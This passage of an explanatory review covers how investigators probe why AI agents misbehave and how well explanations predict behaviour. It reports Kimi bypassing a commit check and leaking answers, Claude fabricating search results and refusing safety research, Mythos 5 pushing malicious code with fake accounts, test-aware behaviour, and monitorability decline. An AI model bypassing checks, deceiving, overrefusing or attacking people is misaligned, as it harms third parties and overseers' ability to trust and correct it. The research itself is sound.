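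In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) and then commit a small file (save it to the project's history). The code already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness.

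If Kimi was lazy, it should take the shortcut less often as the number of errors falls, and it did. Reducing the errors is a better test than removing them all, because with no errors there is nothing to get around, and the shortcut would disappear whatever Kimi's motive was. When a few errors remain, Kimi can still choose either course, but the honest one takes less work than it did with many errors.

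A rival explanation was that Kimi had misunderstood its instructions and thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised leaving them when the investigators described the situation in the third person, but it never did.

They then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it. An agent that knows it has done wrong might try to hide it, so the investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. One option was narrow enough that the reviewer would miss the shortcut. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it would choose this option more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but the investigators found no such difference.

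They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. The second conclusion is much weaker than the first. Kimi may have suspected a test or found the choice of review confusing. It may also have known that it was cutting a corner and been unwilling to hide it. That would count as misalignment under the definition, but this experiment would not detect it.

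Another test of Kimi K2 Thinking raises the same problem as the shutdown dispute. The model had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and it often put the answers to the practice problems in the prompt. It stopped when the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay takes this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But the model may also have inferred from having to write the notes that someone cared whether it was cheating, and that might make a deliberate cheat stop too.

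### When an agent has several motives

Motives are harder to separate when more than one is strong enough to produce the behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised an investigation in which a later model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve a funding email to investors. While doing this, it found that the company's main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs it added a warning about this to the email.

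| Change to the setting | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical problem removed | 35% |
| Sentence about an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Risk to investors removed | 54% |
| Several major motives removed together | about 3% |
| Surveillance replaced by harmless content | 0% |

The investigators distinguished motives from *enabling factors*, which are conditions that encourage the model to act on a concern it already has. They classed the unsupervised workflow as an enabling factor. When the content was harmless, Kimi gave no warnings, whether or not the prompt mentioned the workflow. An enabling factor in this sense doesn't have to be a precondition, since Kimi still gave a warning in about half of the runs where the content was harmful and the prompt didn't mention the workflow.

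Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. Once the investigators had removed several other motives, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An overseer who tested each factor alone would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter, much as someone using the removal test would dismiss both the misread label and the size rule in the museum.

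Kimi's own account did not accurately reflect how strong each motive was. When the investigators required it to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in every run with a warning and ethical concerns in 84% of them. But removing the ethical problem lowered the rate by 30 percentage points, while removing the risk to investors lowered it by only 11.

### Why the remedy depends on the reason

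*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it to show why finding the motive is worth so much effort. If the agent was confused and only wanted to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive safeguards. The filter removes only a precondition of the deletion, like changing the password that the museum's agent had found.

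Developers now publish some investigations of this kind in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The essay summarises several by Anthropic. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model took the planted text for a *prompt injection*, meaning text that someone hides in a web page or document to hijack an agent, and that it had learned in training to ignore such attacks. If Anthropic is right, a fix aimed at the model's loyalty to the company would miss the cause, even though the model appeared to be deceiving users to protect its maker. Teaching the model to tell users when it is ignoring suspicious text would address the cause more directly.

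UK AISI found that models in the Claude 4.5 family refused to help with some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI. A model that wanted to protect itself might also refuse such work. Anthropic examined similar refusals in Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. If so, the refusals should become rarer when researchers give good evidence of who they are.

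Anthropic's explanation for Claude Mythos Preview is less reassuring. The model sometimes finished tasks by aggressive means that the user would not have approved, and Anthropic concluded that the model's eagerness to complete the user's goals outweighed the risk of its actions. The essay lists this among its benign explanations, in the sense that the model had no hostile intent. On this account, the model gave risk too little weight, like the version of the museum's agent that put the risk of losing needed files at 4. A developer would have to change that weight, since the model had no false belief that someone could correct.

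The company that makes the models conducted all three investigations, and it has an interest in explanations that make the misbehavior seem less serious. Outsiders could check the explanations by testing predictions such as the one about refusals.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these experiments assume that the model treats the altered situation as it would a real one, but a real incident shows that this assumption can fail badly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters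 in the exercise.

If that belief was the decisive reason, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in a simulated copy of the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. They cut off the record just before the attack and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

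After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

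Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its plan is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

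In one test, the investigators inferred from Kimi K2 Thinking's third-person advice that it understood it should fix the errors. But Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and still acted as if it hadn't. This weakens the Kimi test, because a model's answer to a question may not reflect what guides it during a long task.

But another possible reason Mythos 5 kept attacking is that it noticed the follow-up was a simulation and correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the work because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

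Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these experiments, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often considered that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because of awareness of being tested.

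Some models instead seem to go along with what they take to be a test or puzzle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and deliberately took that action. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the trials in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures that came after advance notice.

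Interventions are harder to interpret when a change to the situation also changes how much it looks like a test. If an experimenter removes the threat of replacement from the blackmail scenario, the story becomes both less threatening and less contrived, and either change could explain a fall in blackmail.

One check is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the funding email experiment, Kimi K2.5 gave warnings at nearly the same rate in both. But the check detects only suspicions that the model writes down, and it needs plenty of runs in which the model writes none. Such checks may also become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et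 al., 2026), the technical report behind that article, reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

Some models mention a simulation in real use too, so it would be a mistake to discard every run in which a model mentions one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence that alignment has failed.

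## Judging explanations by what they predict

Investigators rarely know the true motive behind a model's misbehaviour, so they test a suspected motive by using it to predict what the model would do in a changed situation. Researchers score explanations the same way. An explanation has high *counterfactual simulatability* if someone who reads it can correctly predict what the model will do on changed inputs. Anyone with access to the model can check these predictions by running it on those inputs, without knowing the true cause of its behaviour.

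Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. An explanation can mislead in this way even when its facts are correct. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it also said pork belly was not hard to find there.

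Chen and colleagues define the *precision* of an explanation *e* as

precision = share of inputs *x*′ in C* for which h_e(*x*′) = o(*x*′)

where C* is the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, h_e(*x*′) is the answer a reader infers, and o(*x*′) is the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was did not correlate with its precision. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect at least some invented justifications.

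Good predictions don't prove that an explanation names the real cause. If one employee had created every folder that the museum's agent reads as "temporary", then "it deletes that employee's folders" would predict deletions just as well as the "temporary" label, until someone tested a case where the two explanations predicted different results.

### How a list of preconditions scores

Suppose an overseer knows that the museum's agent deleted "Temporary exhibitions" and has to predict what the agent will do with ten other old folders. Without an explanation, the overseer guesses that the agent will delete them all. The table shows how many predictions would be right in two tests.

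| Test | No explanation | "It had write access" | "It read the label as 'temporary'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has access to all ten folders but reads only five labels as "temporary" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The agent reads all ten labels as "temporary" but has access to only five folders | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the first test, the agent could delete or archive any of the folders, so write access doesn't help the overseer predict which it will do. In the second test, the agent deletes the folders it has write access to and leaves the others alone, so write access does help. But it helps only an overseer who doesn't already know that deletion requires access, since one who does would score 10 in every column.

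The same explanation can therefore look useless or perfect depending on the test inputs. As in experiments on the agent itself, a fair test has to use inputs that leave more than one action available to the agent.

Precision wouldn't reveal the problem in the first test, because it leaves out inputs for which an explanation implies no answer. Write access implies nothing about whether the agent will delete or archive any of the ten folders, so there would be nothing to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this by requiring a prediction every time and comparing accuracy with and without the explanation:

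gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. In the first test, it is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the label and 0 for write access. In the second test, the gains are reversed.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Many earlier tests used hints that experimenters had planted, so the possible cause was known in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates what causes it. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026. CHIVE has four steps:

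1. **Sample.** The model under study responds to thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
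3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the evaluation.

A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigating agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b".

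| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |

Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggest instead of working through the arithmetic. Changing either name mostly prevented the mistake, so Gemma needed both to make it often. Deleting the function from the script would also have prevented the mistake, but only by removing a precondition for it, whereas Gemma could still have made the mistake with the parameters renamed.

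CHIVE doesn't always enforce this difference. Its fixed question for this case counts a response as free of the mistake if it gives the right range or no range at all. An edit that merely stopped Gemma from mentioning the range would therefore seem to remove a cause of the mistake.

Many of CHIVE's written explanations probably miss or misstate something, so Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results of the experiments instead to make *claims*. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and drop the claims in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the investigating agent thought worth testing.

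They also filtered out claims with vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. After filtering and balancing, 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims remained.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary prose. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a few features, each with a short label.

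A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table shows AUROC scores for Gemma. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
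|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, allowed more or fewer tool calls, or kept all the claims they had filtered out. Claude Fable 5 searched for a night for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

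The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural-language autoencoder, using 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Its outputs described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 3 claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token in the conversation, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

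A museum log that accurately records both write access and a deletion has the same weakness, because a reader still has to work out how the two are related. Vaguer clues about the cause were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions did help the predictor. For example, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was representing this limitation, so the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would still recommend MiniLM after being reminded that chatbots must write replies.

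In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly answered that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

All three tools had worked in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret or an odd habit and then tried to uncover it. Such training often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current conversation, so they stand out. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

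### What the negative result covers

The predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods such as activation patching because altering the model or its prompt comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to predict. Their finding therefore isn't evidence against tools that intervene. It also leaves open whether the activations lack information about causes or the tools fail to extract it.

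Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model might more clearly represent something more sophisticated, such as deceiving a grader. The task is also just a proxy for real uses of the tools, because anyone who can run the model can test a prompt edit directly. Developers need these tools most when they can't run a clean experiment, for example to find out whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour.

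Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, often to support statements about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and note that most system cards don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript. Their advice is more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses the tools itself.

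Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the defence that such tools are for suggesting hypotheses rather than testing them, because in these cases, at least, the harder problem was knowing which hypothesis was right.

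### Whether models know what would have changed their choice

An overseer could also ask the agent what would have made it choose differently. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) put this question to seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Given two to four facts, the models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, a house cost over $1.5 million or a patient had heart disease. The researchers collected each model's answer for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would have reversed each answer.

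When asked for any change that would reverse their answer, the models usually named one that worked, but it was much larger than necessary. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

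The museum's agent would make the first kind of error if it said it would have archived a folder named "Permanent legal records: never delete". That claim is probably true, but it doesn't reveal that the word "temporary" was enough to trigger the deletion. The agent would make the second kind of error if it said "Temporary shows" would have been a safe name.

Later results for large models are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming edits that changed their decisions. But one way of prompting for a rationale produced edits that were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision, so an overseer who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred these worse ones.

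Ordinary written explanations also contain useful information. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from datasets on health and business, with some moral dilemmas. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation of its first answer. The explanations gave a gain of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The model could have given either answer in every case, so a list of preconditions could not have produced these gains.

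The average gain was 43% for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. The model let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model made the car swerve into the men.

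A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single pair of answers could differ by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive for this reason. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

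For the behaviours that CHIVE found, self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B without special training did not help other models predict the results of the edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since CHIVE looks for mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Overseers most need explanations in those same cases.

In one of CHIVE's cases, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the investigating agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Being on the list was a precondition, and the show's fame sounded like a good reason, but its position made most of the difference.

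### Training models to predict themselves

Researchers can also train models on the results of prompt edits, because those results are measurable. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to changed questions. With planted hints, a combined measure of how well the other model could tell whether a hint had affected the answer rose by 35 points, but with more varied changes to the questions, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. A method that does very well on planted hints may therefore help little with other kinds of changes.

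Training can also change how a model behaves, so its explanations might describe how it used to behave. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether removing part of the prompt would change their answer, using the original model's behaviour to determine the correct response. When the trained model behaved differently from the original, its explanations matched its new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Changing the activations behind an answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, which suggests that the answer and the explanation share some computation.

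Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on CHIVE's claims about their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging new claims, including ones from a different source of conversations. Their AUROC scores were within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on these models. Both models also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training.

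The models' answers improved but weren't always reliable. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking the model to judge someone's conduct. After training, Qwen3.5-397B recognised only 11% of the cases in which that opinion had changed its verdict, up from none. The models were also trained to write full explanations. These helped weak models predict the outcomes of edits, but they misled strong models because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

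Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations gave predictive gains 2 to 4 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training. If self-knowledge adds so little, an overseer could train a separate model on an agent's record instead of relying on the agent's honesty.

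### Explanations built from simulations

When a simulator is available, an explainer can run the changed situations before it writes anything. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AXIS that does this for self-driving cars. When a user asks why a car did something, a language model sends up to ten queries to a driving simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or check what one was doing at some moment. It then writes an explanation based on the results.

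In one scenario, a car changes lanes to the left after another car cuts in front of it and slows down. In the removal test, AXIS removes the other car, and the first car stays in its lane. AXIS can also keep the other car there and make the first car stay in its lane, which it finds is slower and less safe. This second query tests the foil, staying in the lane, so it shows what the car gained by changing lanes. AXIS also finds that a third vehicle nearby had no influence.

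The method builds on a theory that people favour causes that correlate with the outcome across similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking because sober drivers on similar roads don't crash, while a drunk driver would probably have crashed even without the tree.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. They compared its explanations with those the same models wrote without the simulator. Claude 3.5 rated how correct each explanation was and used it to predict the car's goal and next action.

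| Language model | Correctness, from 1 to 5: without / with AXIS | Goal predicted: without / with AXIS | Next action predicted: without / with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 / 3.23 | 59% / 73% | 59% / 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 / 3.18 | 50% / 73% | 59% / 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 / 3.59 | 45% / 64% | 27% / 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 / 4.23 | 55% / 68% | 59% / 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 / 4.00 | 50% / 50% | 59% / 50% |

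With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. The simulator therefore seems to help with goals, but the results for actions are mixed. The standard errors are about 10 or 11 percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

The comparison also favours AXIS. AXIS wrote a new explanation after each query, and the researchers reported the one that Claude had rated highest for correctness and user preference. The models without a simulator produced no such series of drafts, so some of the improvement in correctness may come from picking the best of several attempts.

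AXIS did worst where an overseer would most need help. In two scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally, but the language models mostly ignored this and never simulated a vehicle breaking the rules. They also struggled when a hidden vehicle was the reason for a car's action. The simulator shows results only for the cases the models choose to simulate, and they seemed to assume that everyone on the road was driving sensibly.

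## Trials with people who judge an agent's choices

A language model scored AXIS's explanations, but many overseers are people. A person can like an explanation, trust the agent more because of it, and still miss the bad choice it describes. Researchers who test explanations on people have mostly measured which explanations people prefer, how much they trust the agent, how well they predict its choices, or whether they find its faults. Trials that measure fault-finding are the most relevant because finding faults is the overseer's job, but they are harder to run because researchers need an agent whose faults they already know.

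### Which explanation people prefer

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues showed 82 people sample explanations of how an agent behaves as it crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. People tended to prefer explanations of the agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing in every situation) over explanations of a single step.

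Participants in this pilot survey did not have to find a mistake. The museum might also prefer a summary such as "I delete temporary files and archive the rest", but the agent was following that rule, as it interpreted it, when it deleted "Temporary exhibitions". Only an explanation of that one deletion would show that the agent had misread the label.

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) describes a survey in which people explained what cars did in 14 driving scenarios and other people rated the explanations. The quality ratings did not depend on whether the car drove itself or had a human driver. This is some evidence that people want the same things from explanations of what machines do as from explanations of what people do.

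Winikoff asked people to choose between full and contrastive explanations in six situations, three with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive version in the first two pancake situations and the full version in the third. They also preferred the full version when the drone flew off to recharge after agreeing to guide a rescuer. Neither version had a clear lead in the other two drone situations.

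The third pancake situation shows how a badly chosen foil can spoil an explanation. One side of the pancake is ready, and the robot flips it with a spatula. The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". But the explanation didn't mention tossing, and someone watching is more likely to wonder why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting.

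The agent flipped the pancake rather than waiting because the first side was ready. The method left this out because it was not a reason to use a spatula rather than toss the pancake. A reader wondering why the agent didn't wait therefore got a precondition of the flip instead of the reason for it. The full explanation included both, which may be why people preferred it.

### Trust in a system that makes no mistakes

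Winikoff also measured trust in three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, 30 were excluded for failing at least one attention check and another 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104 to analyse. The table shows median trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive explanations | Full explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
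| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in one passage, which doesn't change the ranking.) People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind increased trust significantly compared with no explanation.

Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two situations, the flip with the spatula and the drone's trip to recharge, people who read the full explanation were less confident that it had than people who read no explanation.

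Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations lower confidence. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them things they already knew. Many preconditions are things people already know.

In the drone's case, readers may have lost some confidence for a simpler, sensible reason. Its full explanation included the fact that it had received no new requests, but readers had just learned that it had accepted a request to guide someone.

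The groups given full and contrastive explanations did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. People felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in only one of the six situations, with a *p*-value of 0.041. If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

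Winikoff's systems were meant to be trustworthy, so the trial included no bad choices for participants to catch, which is the larger problem for an overseer. Suppose the museum tested two explanations on people who had to approve or reject its agent's deletions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What people read | Good deletions approved | Bad deletions approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 80% |
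| How the agent read each label | 95% | 20% |
| A list of the agent's permissions | 95% | 95% |

If the trial included only good deletions, the two explanations would look equally useful. But if three of 200 deletions were bad, people who read the labels would catch 2.4 of them on average, people who read the permissions would catch 0.15, and people who read no explanation would catch 0.6. So people who trust a well-behaved agent more may catch more of its errors or fewer.

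### Predicting the agent's next action

Prediction is a stricter test than trust because predictions can be checked against the agent's behaviour. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict how an agent would move in a maze. The explanations were decision trees, in which a reader finds the agent's next move by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about its position.

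A complete tree always ended in a move, while a contrastive tree could also end in the instruction to do the same as "Alice", whose simple rule participants had memorised. Alice moved up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and did not move if something blocked the way.

| Length of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster |
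|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Only the contrastive tree short | 84% | 92% | Neither |
| Only the complete tree short | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Both long | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Contrastive trees were never significantly faster or easier to use, even when they were much shorter. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. They excluded the 36 of their 87 recruits who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who find such trees fairly easy to read.

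This is evidence against making people learn a foil, but it provides little evidence about contrastive reasons. The trees showed where the agent's moves differed from Alice's, but not why. An overseer who asks why the museum's agent didn't archive a folder already has the foil in mind and wants to know what led the agent to reject it.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations that bear on the agent's reasons. The agent controls a tank in a game and repeatedly chooses which of several objects to attack. The 124 participants had no training in AI. After each decision, some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each option, some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation of it, and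 at the end they described how the agent worked.

In Anderson and colleagues' trial, only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled everyone who saw reward bars, they also did significantly better than everyone else. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

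The results for prediction were much less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, a person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. At two other decisions, no group beat the 25% expected from random guessing. No group showed signs of improving as it saw more decisions.

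Reward bars did help people predict one surprising habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, even when a tank was attacking a friendly city. Many people expected it to defend the city. Only 19 correctly predicted the first decision of this kind, and about two thirds of them had seen reward bars. None of the agent's six reward types was for damaging or destroying enemy tanks, so people who saw the bars could notice that it gained nothing directly from attacking one.

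An overseer needs this sort of fact because it shows what the agent ignores. A person who sees only the agent's actions is likely to assume that it wants what a sensible player would want. But people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps, which matters if an overseer has hundreds of decisions to review.

Good predictions can also come from explanations that don't describe the agent. Anderson and colleagues mention a StarCraft II trial with 120 people in which the early version of Madumal and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives. That version modelled only the game, but it could still help people predict a competent agent, because such an agent usually does what there is good reason to do. It would be least reliable when the agent makes a mistake.

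### Maps that work as hints

Puri and colleagues tested whether people can use an explanation to do the agent's task themselves. Their method, SARFA, produces a map highlighting the chess pieces that matter to a particular move. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 strong club players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map, a SARFA map, or a map from one of two less selective methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues.

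| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
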